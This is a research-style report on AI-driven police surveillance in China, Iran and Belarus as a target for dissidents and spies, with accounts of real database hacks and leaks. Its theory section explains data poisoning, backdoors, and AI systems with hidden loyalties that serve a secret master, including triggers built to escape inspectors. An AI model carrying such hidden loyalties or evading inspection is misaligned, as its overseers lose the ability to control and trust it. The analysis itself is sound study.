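# AI enforcement systems as targets for dissidents and foreign intelligence services

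## How a state enforces its rule with AI, and where such a system can be attacked

Governments that do not face free elections stay in power partly by finding and punishing people who disobey. For most of history they relied on officers, informers and paper files. Over the past quarter century many have added cameras, databases and artificial intelligence (AI), which is software that learns from examples to recognise a face, transcribe a phone call or estimate how dangerous a person is. The sensors, the databases, the AI models and the police procedures that turn an alert into an arrest together form an *enforcement system*. Its *attack surface* is all the points where an outsider or a disloyal insider can get into the system or influence it. China has built the largest such system, and leaks, public tenders and official boasting make it unusually easy to study.

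### From work units to "smart policing"

Long before it had computers, the Chinese Communist Party kept watch on people through work units, household registration and secret personal files. Migration and private business loosened those controls after 1979, as Human Rights Watch recounts in *China's Algorithms of Repression*, and the protests of 1989 convinced the leadership that it needed new ones. Around 2000 the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, began the Golden Shield Project to link police records nationwide. Skynet, which put video cameras in public gathering places, followed in 2011. A later programme, Sharp Eyes, aimed at full video coverage of "key public spaces". Official documents quoted by ChinaFile justified it on the grounds that people with all sorts of grievances could now band together across jurisdictions. By 2017 the country's security chief was briefing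 the top leadership on using AI to predict threats to social order, according to *Behind the Golden Shield* (Schwarck 2017).

"Smart policing" is the official name for the effort, under way since about 2017, to give ordinary officers access to all this data. *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025) examines a 2018 handbook on the subject from Tsinghua University. Much of the handbook covers common data formats, storage, and ways to search the records of 1.3 billion people quickly. Its screenshots of a police application in Hunan province also reveal the political purpose. The application's opening page counts the "ethnic minorities" in an officer's district alongside the ex-convicts and drug addicts.

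The infrastructure connecting police systems matters because China's police bureaus are fragmented. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) argue that Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security without unifying the bureaucracy beneath it. They describe AI as a way to work around this fragmentation without changing the bureaucracy's structure.

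### One borrowed car

Xinjiang offers the clearest view of such a system at work. The authorities in this north-western Chinese region have held up to a million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in camps, and police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the officers' phone app in early 2018 and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineer it. In a hypothetical case based on the functions Human Rights Watch described, a man in Xinjiang borrows his cousin's car.

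A camera at a checkpoint photographs the number plate, and a machine beside it reads the driver's identity card or face. Elsewhere on the route, devices pick up the unique address of the driver's phone. Each of these sensors can be attacked. An attacker can cover a camera, alter what stands in front of it, or break into it remotely and watch, as intruders did with Tehran's cameras. An attacker can also tap the network behind the sensors to see the footage, or cut the line to stop the police from seeing it.

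A *fusion platform* then adds the sighting to the man's profile. This software merges records from cameras, tickets, payments and phones into one profile per person. IJOP files everything under the national identity number, where officials may already have entered the man's height, blood type, political affiliation and relatives. The merged data store is the most valuable target in the system for an intruder. Each merger also weakens *compartmentalization*, the older practice of keeping databases and agencies apart so that one breach does not open the rest. Police do not always protect the merged data. *Shanghai police-database breach exposes lax data protection*, from MERICS, found that the breached database was run without following basic data security rules.

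The next step is to decide whether the sighting matters, and IJOP did this more crudely than its reputation suggests. Much of it appeared to run on plain if-then rules, such as one to investigate any driver who is not the car's registered owner. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), which compares six systems in six countries, likewise concludes that simple rules determined detentions in Xinjiang, rather than a trained model's predictions. Machine learning was used earlier in the process, in the cameras' recognition software.

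A system that uses a model to make judgments can also be attacked through the training data, the model itself and the chips that run it. *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (China Media Project, 2026) describes a Chinese patent for a system that would flag incidents as they begin and, when it missed one, go back over the recordings to improve. In principle, people on the street would therefore have some influence over what the model learns.

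Prediction at scale requires many chips. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) examines leaked files from Geedge Networks, which sells a commercial version of China's internet censorship system. Geedge's researchers were exploring whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could predict what "harmful" individuals would do next. In 2024 they complained of a shortage of processors and shifted towards older, more static methods. Benson and Goldstein attribute the shortage largely to American export controls and infer that the work slowed. They also say that outsiders don't know how well the predictions work.

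In Xinjiang, the alert reaches an officer's phone as an "investigative mission". The officer questions the man, notes whether he uses any of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, including WhatsApp, and records whether he needs further investigation. An attacker can bribe an operator like this officer or steal a password. How much access the attacker gains depends on the system's design. IJOP required a superior's approval before an officer could open someone's full profile. According to NetAskari's reading of the Hunan application, a single login appeared to give access to hotel stays, train journeys, call records and bank records without a court order. Operators can also damage a system by mistake, and for years many officers lacked the training to enter data properly.

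The police then decide whether to act. They could ask the man in the car a few questions, ban him from leaving his district, or send him to a camp. They can act quickly. *The party's AI* (2025), a study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), retells a case that a police newspaper described in 2020, in which the system in Hangzhou matched a man on the street to a known fugitive and officers arrested him within 17 minutes.

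All of these steps depend on the supplier, which in Xinjiang was a subsidiary of CETC, a state-owned military contractor. A supplier may keep *vendor access*, the ability to see the system's data or change its operation after the sale. A spy who infiltrates the supplier may gain that access too.

### In use, on order and for sale

Accounts of Chinese policing often fail to distinguish the systems police use from those their bureaus have ordered or vendors have promised. Police do use IJOP, and they have used tracking to find the homes of people who joined the 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns, including some who had covered their faces. In Hong Kong, the police switched on facial recognition across their SmartView camera network on 16 November 2026. They say officers review whatever the software flags, according to *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national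 security* (Zhao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

Tenders and contracts show what an office wanted and was ready to pay for, but not whether the product works. In a 2023 tender, Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai, sought software that would watch crowds through some 2,300 video feeds and raise an alarm. A state-owned company won about $2 million to analyse the movements and habits of people in one south-western county, according to Wang (2025), in *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream*.

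ASPI warns that officials and vendors both have a motive to exaggerate what these systems can do. The most alarming claims come from trade fairs. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports that firms at a Beijing exhibition in June 2026 showed cameras that they said could measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation". A test dashboard for the police of Zhangjiakou, which NetAskari examined in *Sharp Eyes*, gave every person in it the same "risk level" of 63%. *AI-empowered safety* (2026), from the state-run magazine Beijing Review, credits AI as a main driver of China's growing safety and cites a 12.8% fall in criminal cases in 2025, but a fall in recorded cases doesn't by itself show what caused it.

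Inflated claims may still help the police. Alison Sile Chen-Zhao, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Wang that surveillance does not need to be highly accurate to work, as long as people believe someone is watching.

### What an attacker can want

*Reading* a system means watching through it while it keeps running. An attacker can do this with access to its sensors, networks or data stores, or with stolen logins. *Exposing* it means publishing its contents, which usually come from a data store or a supplier's files; the Geedge leak is an example. *Disabling* it means stopping it, most directly by cutting the network, wrecking the data store or withholding chips and maintenance. *Misleading* it means making it give wrong answers, through the sensor, the training data, the model or the officer who types in the record.

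These aims conflict. Anyone secretly reading the system's data needs the system to keep running and its owner to suspect nothing. Publishing the data warns the owner, and disabling cameras cuts off the spy's information. A foreign service that has spent years gaining access may therefore prefer to leave the system running, even if the people under it would like to see it destroyed.

Misleading an enforcement system can cause two kinds of error. The system can miss a real opponent (a *false negative*), which helps the opposition, or flag a harmless person as a threat (a *false positive*), which has mixed effects. Benson and Goldstein point out that false positives can widen repression, since they harm innocent people and spread fear. But they also take up officers' time. One Xinjiang official described colleagues red-eyed with exhaustion from keeping up with the work IJOP generated, even though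 no one was feeding it false alarms.

This report distinguishes three techniques for misleading a model. The first, *data poisoning*, means adding examples to the training data so that the model learns something its owner did not intend. If someone adds a few hundred photographs of green apples labelled "pear" to the training data for a fruit-sorting app, the app will learn to call green apples pears.

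A *backdoor* in a model is a hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition. For example, an app might name garden birds correctly unless the picture contains a yellow sticker, in which case it answers "penguin". Ordinary testing would probably miss this, because testers have no reason to try the sticker. Poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor. The word also covers a hidden way into a device or program, such as a second garage-door code that the installer never mentioned.

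An *adversarial input* is an image, text or object that an attacker designs to make a model misclassify it, without altering the model. For example, software might label a photograph of a cat as a toaster because of faint changes that no person would notice. In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, Barez, Friend and colleagues want researchers to develop tools of this kind for citizens, including face-scrambling on phones. They concede that such tools tend to stop working when the owner updates the model.

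None of the three does much against a rule like the one about the borrowed car, because the rule wasn't learned from training data. An opponent has to either learn the rule and avoid triggering it or falsify the record it applies to. An exposed rulebook may therefore be more useful against a rule-based system than any way of manipulating images.

### Who attacks

| Attacker | Access | Resources | Usual goals |
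|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic dissidents | Their own faces, phones and records; seldom a login | Little money, high risk of arrest | Escaping notice, documenting abuse |
| Exiles | Contacts at home, freedom to publish | Some outside money and technical help; relatives within the state's reach | Exposing the system, helping people inside avoid it |
| Disloyal insiders | Passwords, code, knowledge of procedure | They need few | Conscience, grievance or money |
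| Foreign intelligence services | Remote intrusion, recruited insiders, sometimes suppliers | Large budgets, years of patience | Reading in secret, keeping the option to disable |
| Criminals | Whatever has weak protection, and officials who sell data | Varied | Profit from stolen records |

The rows overlap in practice. Exiles publish insiders' files, and a foreign service can pose as a dissident group. Insiders stand out because they can obtain so much with few resources, and the builders of IJOP seem to have planned for them. The app logs officers' locations when they submit information and scores them on their tasks. The campaign it served also detained officials whom the authorities thought disloyal.

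### More open to subversion, or less

Those precautions point to the main attraction of automation for an authoritarian ruler. Human officers take bribes, tire, and sometimes refuse orders or change sides (*defection*). Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, calls the present apparatus corrupt, costly and labour-intensive, and writes that the party wants one "staffed" by AI, drones and robots. A camera won't disobey out of sympathy for a relative in the crowd, but an enemy abroad can target its software, manufacturer and network connection without recruiting anyone. Rinaldi and Mei conclude that China's programme may create new vulnerabilities while it tries to remove old ones. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, has warned that enemies could use AI to threaten the country's political order and expose weak points in critical systems, according to Business Standard's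 *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). Automating coercion makes such a state less open to subversion only if the new weaknesses are smaller than the old ones.

Several kinds of evidence bear on that balance. Theory can show which way a ruler's incentives pull, but not how strongly. Reports of hacks and leaks prove that people have got in, but they omit intruders who kept quiet. Laboratory experiments can establish that a model is able to carry a hidden behaviour, though researchers choose the conditions and don't have to deceive a real police force. Trade and policy records show who depends on whose chips and software. Studies of security services and data across many countries come closest to measuring the outcome that matters, whether a regime survives, but they have the most trouble separating the effect of AI from everything else about the regime.

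Most of this record concerns databases and cameras with AI added. Sania and colleagues found little public information about the models or training data in five of the six systems they studied. AI that makes decisions on its own hardly appears outside sales literature. *How to catch a baddie* (Tay, 2026) describes a robot dog, shown at a police fair in September 2026, whose sellers promise it will fire a net at anyone who raises a knife. The Zhangjiang tender called for software that would automatically enforce the law against badly parked cars and street vendors.

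## Theoretical arguments on whether replacing people with machines makes a regime safer

An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow one. Political scientists call this the *guardianship dilemma*. A ruler can build a powerful army and risk a coup, or keep it weak and risk being unable to suppress mass protests. Machines seem to avoid this dilemma because they have no political ambitions, but they carry out the commands of whoever controls their software, and the ruler may not know who that is.

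### Guards who can refuse

*Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (Svolik 2012), an essay on the Arab uprisings of 2011, explains that police and security agencies handle everyday repression but have too few people to stop tens of thousands of protesters, so soldiers are a dictator's last resort. Tunisia's presidents had deliberately kept their army small, badly equipped and out of politics. When protests overwhelmed the police, the army's chief of staff defied an order to help the police, and President Ben Ali fled. Egypt's army had been central to repression since 1952 and had its own businesses and legal privileges. It also abandoned its president, apparently expecting to keep those privileges under the next government. In Syria, the ruling family had filled key posts with fellow Alawites, a religious minority. Those officers had reason to fear falling with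 the regime, and the army fought for it.

Svolik quotes the philosopher David Hume, who wrote in 1741 that a tyrant could drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". Automation could make the guards' opinion irrelevant.

Replacing soldiers with machines would also remove a passive kind of disloyalty, because a machine has no career to protect under the next government. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, points out that an army can bring down a ruler just by staying in its barracks. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little reason to fight for the old one unless the rebels threaten the whole elite.

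Today's enforcement systems, however, mostly do the work of watchers and clerks, while soldiers remain in place. Watchers can also cause trouble for rulers. *Preventive Repression*, by Dragu and Przeworski, models security agencies that stop opponents from organising, whose agents can use their position to gain political influence or enrich themselves through corruption. Software that did some of this work without those risks would help a ruler even if every soldier stayed human. Surveillance also makes repression cheaper and more precise, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021). If police can find the organisers before a march, the ruler doesn't have to depend on the army's willingness to fire on it.

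The dilemma may also be weaker than it looks. A general who seizes power inherits the ruler's enemies, and McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, built a mathematical model around that fact. Suppose the general's forces have strength *x* (their resources multiplied by the general's competence) and the ruler's own defences have strength 1. A coup succeeds with probability *x*/(*x*+1). The army then has to defeat a threat of size *T*, which may be foreign or domestic, and does so with probability *x*/(*x*+*T*). Ruling is worth 1 to the general, a loyal general's position is worth *b*, defeat is worth nothing, and attempting a coup costs *c*. The general does better by rebelling when

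*x*/(*x*+*T*) × (*x*/(*x*+1) − *b*) > *c*

With a strong army (*x* = 9), a fairly comfortable general (*b* = 0.5) and a coup cost of 0.1, the left side is 0.36 if the threat is small (*T* = 1), and the general rebels. If the threat is large (*T* = 81), it falls to 0.04 and the general stays loyal, because power is worth little to someone who will probably lose it to the next enemy. McMahon and Slantchev show that a ruler who knows the size of the threat can always keep the general loyal by adjusting pay and resources, though this sometimes makes the army less effective. A coup becomes a risk when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who expects a large threat may then give the general enough weapons for a coup, while the general knows that the threat is small.

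Automation changes this calculation in two ways. First, replacing a general with a machine removes the general's temptation, because a machine gains nothing from seizing power. But a person who can secretly command the machine has the same temptation, and perhaps a much lower *c*. Second, the enforcement system informs the ruler's estimate of *T*. A ruler who can see the data directly relies less on the generals' reports. Karpa and colleagues note that governments without enough independent information can become dependent on their security services, which can exploit this to pursue their own agendas. Software could end that dependence or transfer it to the people who administer the software.

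### A regime with no guards to lose

The most ambitious argument for automation concerns *lock-in*, the idea that advanced AI, far more capable than the machines in a police control room, could fix important features of a society for an extremely long time. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, called lock-in a weak point in his own case for the importance of this century, partly because no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) then examined the idea at length in *AGI and Lock-in*. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They do not claim that anyone will build one, and the goal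 could be democracy as easily as one family's rule.

They argue that an institution could preserve its goals in an AI system and ask it about new cases, whereas written constitutions leave gaps that later readers fill as they like. Keeping several copies would protect the stored goals from corruption. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of corruption, and the faults are independent, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and among five copies about 1 time in 100,000. Each added pair of copies cuts the risk again by a large factor.

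The institution then needs staff who share its goals. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about this, because AI systems have to learn about a changing world and learning might shift their values. They suggest that the institution could often reset systems to a thoroughly tested state and have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. For a grave decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original system, brief each differently and have them debate. Supervisors could also examine a system's internal computations, which they can't do with a human officer. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that such an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

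Rebels would then have few ways to succeed. Finnveden and colleagues divide past revolts into those that essential supporters joined or allowed and those that could have succeeded even if those supporters had united against them. Loyal machines in every critical post would prevent the first kind, and overwhelming force would prevent the second. If necessary, the institution could assign an AI to watch each resident. They cite 2022 prices of about $10 an hour to rent hardware with roughly the capacity of a human brain, or about $88,000 per resident per year, and expected that cost to fall a long way.

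All of this depends on strong security. Keeping many copies protects against accidents because accidents affect each copy independently, but Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can assume the same of larger-scale interference. An intruder who alters the master version before the institution distributes it alters every copy made from it. The majority vote will then preserve the alteration and reject any surviving unaltered copy as faulty.

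To get lasting safety from such a design, a ruler would therefore need to be sure that the original goals were the ruler's own and that nobody else could issue an update or order a reset. The trusted version used for comparison would have to be clean, and the systems doing the checking could not share the flaw they were checking for. Finnveden and colleagues also assume that their institution has "uncontested military and economic dominance", which no existing autocracy has and which removes foreign intelligence services from the problem. Even with this assumption, they name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about threats to that dominance, because centralised power might let a hack do worldwide damage that it could not do otherwise.

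### One hidden change

Conspiracies among people are fragile because any recruit may talk. Suppose each officer a plotter approaches has a 1% chance of informing the ruler. A plotter who approaches 20 officers has about an 82% chance of keeping the secret, while one who approaches a thousand has about 1 chance in 23,000. Real plotters recruit a few commanders and count on the rest to follow or stand aside, so a coup is more feasible than the second figure suggests, but persuading those commanders still takes time and leaves people who could report the plot.

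Someone who wants to subvert machines that share software may need to recruit very few people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe AI systems with *hidden loyalties*, which appear to serve their official owner but are built to act for someone else when the chance comes. The most likely culprits are insiders with access to a model before it is deployed, whether a developer's leaders or engineers or senior officials. If AI systems help to build their successors, one with a hidden loyalty could pass it on. The plotter would not need to control every weapon, since coups have succeeded with a small part of an army while the rest did not intervene.

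Davidson and colleagues also describe the open version, in which a head of state replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to that one person. This would solve the guardianship dilemma in the ruler's favour by ending the dependence on generals, but it would make the ruler dependent on engineers.

Automation replaces frequent small failures with rare large ones. Suppose each of a thousand officers has an independent 5% chance of refusing a shameful order. The ruler should expect about fifty refusals and has practically no chance of facing a thousand. A thousand machines running the same program will normally produce no refusals, but if an attacker has tampered with the program, they can all fail at once. Human defections are not fully independent either, as a general's refusal in Tunisia showed, but a general has to refuse in front of other people.

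The argument also works on a smaller scale, closer to present enforcement systems. A city's face-recognition software with a hidden loyalty could ignore ten particular faces, which might be enough for an opposition leader or a foreign spy, even though the software couldn't carry out a coup.

Some writers think the machines themselves are the danger. Veitch, a legal theorist at the University of Hong Kong, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. AI agents, which act without step-by-step instructions, can cross borders that police cannot. A state can't imprison or frighten them, and they only simulate loyalty. Veitch also expects economies that need less human labour to leave citizens redundant and disaffected. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in SpotMedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators* that an AI may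 have to manipulate only one person in a dictatorship, whereas an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the courts, state governors and the press.

Veitch's point about punishment is weaker than it sounds, because a ruler does not need to frighten a machine that technicians can retrain or switch off. A machine without loyalty also lacks ambition, greed and shame. The point applies more strongly to the people behind the machine. Fear of punishment restrains an officer who would have to disobey in public, but it may not restrain a programmer whose sabotage looks like an ordinary bug. Veitch's remarks about agents that relocate and multiply concern highly autonomous systems, so they have little bearing on a rule about borrowed cars. His observation that any state can be hacked from abroad already applies.

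### What the public knows

Controlling the machines is not enough to make a regime safe, because the regime also depends on what its subjects believe about one another. In *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy*, Farrell and Schneier (2018) treat a country as an information system with an attack surface. They distinguish *common political knowledge*, which people broadly agree on, from *contested political knowledge*, which they disagree about.

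Democracies and autocracies need opposite things to be common knowledge. In a stable democracy, citizens agree on how elections work and who the parties are, but nobody knows who will be in charge in ten years. In a stable autocracy, everyone knows who is in charge, but the opposition's strength and possible alliances are unclear. Widespread false stories therefore harm a democracy by making people doubt vote counts or wonder which movements are real. They can help an autocrat, who benefits when no one can tell a genuine opposition group from a puppet.

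Autocracies, by contrast, are vulnerable when hidden discontent becomes public. Farrell and Schneier give the example of Tunisia, where the regime required everyone to support it in public, so people who detested it couldn't tell how many others did too. The government failed to pay attention to Facebook in time, and citizens used it to share complaints and then, after an incident set off protests, to organise demonstrations quickly.

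An enforcement system fits poorly into this scheme because, to suppress the opposition, the police compile what the regime needs to keep from the public: how many people are discontented, where they live and who their friends are. Publishing this information could do more political damage than switching off the cameras for a night. But a leaked file on every resident of a city could also backfire, because it might convince residents that the state sees everything and frighten them into staying at home. By Farrell and Schneier's reasoning, the effect of a leak depends largely on whether readers learn mainly about the state's reach or about each other's discontent.

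The theory concerns public knowledge and doesn't address what happens when someone floods the police's own databases with false records. Even a ruler who welcomes confusion among citizens wants the police to have accurate information.

### Keys, inspection and manual control

Whether machines make a ruler safer depends heavily on who holds the keys, the passwords and cryptographic codes that authorise changes. A ruler who holds them alone probably can't read the software and has to trust whoever explains it, and the keys may be lost when the ruler dies. Sharing them recreates the guardianship dilemma on a smaller scale. Suppose five officials hold keys and any three can approve a change. Three conspirators can then take over the system, and three who refuse to act can block an urgent repair. If all five must agree, a takeover needs all five, but a single official can block any change. Paine's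 two kinds of disloyalty, the coup and the refusal to help, therefore remain possible, but among five people instead of fifty thousand. Davidson and colleagues recommend spreading oversight of powerful AI among several parties, which protects well against a coup but requires the sharing of control that a dictator is trying to avoid.

The best argument that machines are safer is that they can be inspected. An officer can hide disloyalty, but technicians can copy a program, run it in thousands of invented situations and compare it with last year's version. A change planted in the program also has to escape every later inspection. If inspectors had a 20% chance of finding it each year, it would have about an 11% chance of lasting ten years.

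That calculation depends on how good the inspectors are, and Finnveden and colleagues describe a backdoor that would be hard for them to find. Its trigger might be an input that testers can't produce but the system can recognise, such as the answer to a mathematical puzzle that is easy to check and practically impossible to solve. They propose supervising a system whenever it meets something plainly unprecedented, and reading its internal computations directly. Researchers have trained hidden behaviours into models in experiments, so backdoors are possible, but this doesn't establish how often a police force's inspectors would find one. If they did, the ruler would also be unsure which later versions descend from the corrupted one.

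Keeping people who can take over from the machines limits the damage from an attack. If a police force still has officers who know their districts and can work from paper and radio, an attacker who disables its software makes it slower and clumsier. If the force has dismissed them, the same attack may leave it unable to tell what is happening. Experienced officers can also notice when the system's answers make no sense. But they are the same people who take bribes, leak files and refuse orders, so a ruler who keeps enough of them to survive the loss of the machines also keeps much of the guardianship dilemma. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter points out that a person who seizes power with AI has to trust it and can't easily use humans to control it. A ruler who has automated the security forces to avoid depending on people is in much the same position.

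The argument that automation makes a regime safer is strongest when the regime has trustworthy engineers, good inspectors and no capable foreign enemy. A single important change to the system could make the regime less safe if it went undetected, but only if someone could exploit it at the right moment. Spying alone may not disrupt enforcement, since a camera network can keep sending police to the right addresses while spies read its data for years.

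### What each argument predicts

The two sides make different predictions about real regimes, most of them easier to check than whether hidden loyalties exist. Finding no hidden loyalties would not show which side is right, because none would be found if security had prevented them all or if they were all perfectly concealed.

| Claim | If it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
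| Automation removes the danger of defection | Regimes with extensive automation survive even when many officers refuse orders | Such regimes still fall when soldiers or police stand aside |
| Copies and checks keep a system faithful to its owner | Owners find intrusions quickly and restore clean versions; a breach stays local | Intruders remain for years, or one flaw opens many sites |
| One hidden change can replace a large conspiracy | A few insiders or a supplier can alter many devices, and the change passes ordinary inspection | Inspections or routine updates usually remove planted changes |
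| Control passes from generals to keyholders | Rulers divide access, watch their engineers and distrust foreign suppliers | Rulers leave administrators and suppliers alone, and come to no harm |
| Autocracies suffer when discontent becomes common knowledge | Leaks matter most when they show citizens how many others share their views | Such leaks reach a wide public and change nothing, while floods of false stories shake the regime |
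| Human staff limit the damage from an attack | Police with experienced officers keep working through an outage; heavily automated forces lose control | Outages do equal harm to both |

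## The record of hacks and leaks of police and surveillance databases

Since 2020, outsiders have repeatedly obtained police records, prison footage and suppliers' files from authoritarian states. They mostly published or sold what they took, and sometimes also shut systems down. No one reported tampering with an AI model in any of the cases below. The cases concern how well governments protect the information that automation gathers, and what happens when that protection fails.

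### Databases left open

In summer 2022, hackers put up for sale what they described as Shanghai police records on a billion people. They had wiped the original database and left a note demanding ten bitcoin. Anyone could have reached the database without a password for more than a year, according to MERICS, and its software dated from 2017. Journalists checked personal details and incidents in the hackers' samples and found them correct, but the figure of a billion is the hackers' claim.

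The records had many gaps and errors. About 76% of the people in the sample had no recorded ethnicity, dates came in three formats, and the code for an unknown age made many people appear to be over a hundred. These flaws hinder a police force trying to predict behaviour more than a thief, who needs only one correct record at a time. Censors removed discussion of the breach from the Chinese internet, and MERICS thought it unlikely that the people in the files would get any redress.

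In January 2026, the researcher who runs NetAskari, a former correspondent in China, found the Zhangjiakou dashboard that gave everybody the same risk level. The login page already had a username and password filled in, according to NDTV's *How China's Surveillance Network Follows Foreigners Into Their Homes*, which summarises a New York Times investigation. The researcher therefore didn't need to search for a weakness. The dashboard held close to 12,000 entries, covering more than 700 foreigners living in the city and over 300 foreign reporters, some of whom had never been there.

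The finder could authenticate part of the data himself. *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* (Zheng, 2026) reports that he found his own record, along with those of almost every foreign journalist based in Beijing around 2021. NetAskari recognised the portraits as the kind officials take when journalists renew their visas, so someone with access to government files had supplied them. Other photographs came from the face-recognition gates of a ski resort.

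How the police used the dashboard is less clear. NetAskari describes it as a test system without live data, though a log of recent logins listed several police stations. The New York Times linked it to Origin Dynamic, a Beijing company that sells surveillance equipment to police. The site had disappeared by the time the press reported the discovery in May 2026. Anyone else who found it before it disappeared could have copied the same passport numbers.

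### Files and footage from police networks and a supplier

In May 2022 Adrian Zenz, a German researcher who studies Xinjiang, and a group of news organisations published the Xinjiang Police Files. Zenz said an anonymous hacker had taken them from police computers in two of the region's counties. The files included more than 2,800 photographs of detainees and instructions to shoot people who tried to escape from the camps. BBC reporters asked Uyghurs in Europe and the United States for the names and identity numbers of missing relatives, and found several of those relatives in the police spreadsheets. Germany's foreign minister called for a transparent investigation. China's government dismissed the material as a smear.

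An earlier collection with a similar name, the Xinjiang Papers, reportedly reached the press through an official in the security apparatus. MERICS regards that leak as an inside job involving data that the authorities had properly secured.

Two Iranian cases involve cameras. In 2021 an exile group published footage of guards abusing inmates at Tehran's Evin prison. The head of Iran's prison service confirmed that the footage was authentic by publicly accepting responsibility for what it showed. A year later another group posted gigabytes of footage and internal data on the messaging app Telegram and said it had hacked over 5,000 cameras around Tehran, according to SecurityWeek's *Iran Built a Vast Camera Network to Control Dissent*. Iran's government had plenty of warning that its cameras could be hacked, but Israel later used the city's cameras to track Iranian leaders.

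The Geedge leak exposed a supplier rather than a police force. On 11 September 2025, more than 500 GB of source code, work logs and internal messages appeared online. They came from Geedge and from MESA Lab, a state research group that had trained many of Geedge's engineers. Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* calls it the largest leak of internal documents in the history of China's internet censorship system. Wu found that many people named in MESA's published history also appear as contributors to Geedge's code, which is good evidence that the files are real.

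The files left the company at least nine months before the public saw them, because a research consortium first spent that long indexing, translating and interpreting them. Wu does not identify who took them. The documents list Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan as customers. A later section uses them to examine how much a seller can still do to a system after delivery.

### The Belarusian Cyber Partisans

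The longest campaign of this kind comes from Belarus. In August 2020 Alexander Lukashenko, president since 1994, claimed a landslide in an election that the opposition and Western governments called fraudulent, and police arrested tens of thousands of protesters. In September, a few IT workers calling themselves the Cyber Partisans began hacking government websites. Their first known operation put a picture of a silly-looking general on the president's website, according to DFRLab's *Lukashenka's regime confused about Belarus Cyber Partisans' activity* (2020). They also added Lukashenko to the police's "most wanted" list.

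By July 2021 the Belarusian Cyber Partisans had hacked into the interior ministry's systems. The group then had about fifteen members, three or four of whom did the hacking. They told Somerville (2021), in *'The regime is bleeding brains'*, that none of them were professional hackers. But in Gallagher's *The hackers trying to overthrow Belarusian leader Lukashenko*, a spokesman said that some had tested network security for a living.

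The group also had help from an affiliate who got into a government building and broke into the network from there, the spokesman said. BYPOL, an organisation of Belarusian police officers who had quit and mostly gone into exile, advised the hackers on some of the systems. A member of the group told DW that ministry officials had ignored basic precautions and often used the same password (*Belarus hackers vow to overthrow regime*, 2021).

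The hackers took the traffic police's records of vehicles and drivers and the national passport database, including its restricted section on secret-service staff. They also took ten years of emergency calls and the ministry's personnel files, according to CEPA, a research institute in Washington. Many of the ministry's public services failed between 8 and 16 July. The ministry blamed the failures on an "abnormal heatwave", and the hackers named their operation after it.

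DW tested the claim by giving the group the name of one of its Belarusian employees. Within minutes DW received the person's passport photographs, registered address and details of their parents, and the data contained the same typing error as the real passport. Belarusian journalists confirmed that the passport database was authentic. Lukashenko came close to admitting the loss on 17 August, when he told officials who could not protect their computers to write by hand and put the papers in a drawer.

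The most damaging material was an archive of telephone calls the ministry had tapped, many of them between its own police commanders. In one call, a man the hackers identified as a senior Minsk police officer hears that people are sitting peacefully on park benches and orders his subordinate to throw them to the ground and beat them. The group gave the Washington Post a list of about 10,000 calls. The newspaper could not verify who was speaking, but no official had publicly disputed the recordings, according to Charter 97's *How Belarus’s ‘Cyber Partisans’ Exposed Secrets Of Lukashenko’s Crackdowns*, which reprints the newspaper's report.

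The size of the archive is uncertain. The group told the Post that it had access to 5.3 million recordings, while its spokesman told Gallagher that the recordings totaled one to two million minutes. Somerville reports hundreds of thousands of hours, but two million minutes is only about 33,000 hours. Journalists confirmed that the group had real data but could not confirm how much.

The archive also shows a risk of using surveillance to solve the guardianship dilemma. A ruler who distrusts police commanders can record their calls and use the recordings to keep them in line, as the hackers believed Lukashenko was doing. But the recordings are also evidence of the crimes those commanders committed for the ruler, and one break-in can expose them all. The ministry had apparently listened to allies as well. CyberScoop's *Belarusian hacktivist group releases purported Belarusian wiretapped audio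 of Russian embassy* reports that the group later released what it said were wiretaps of the Russian embassy.

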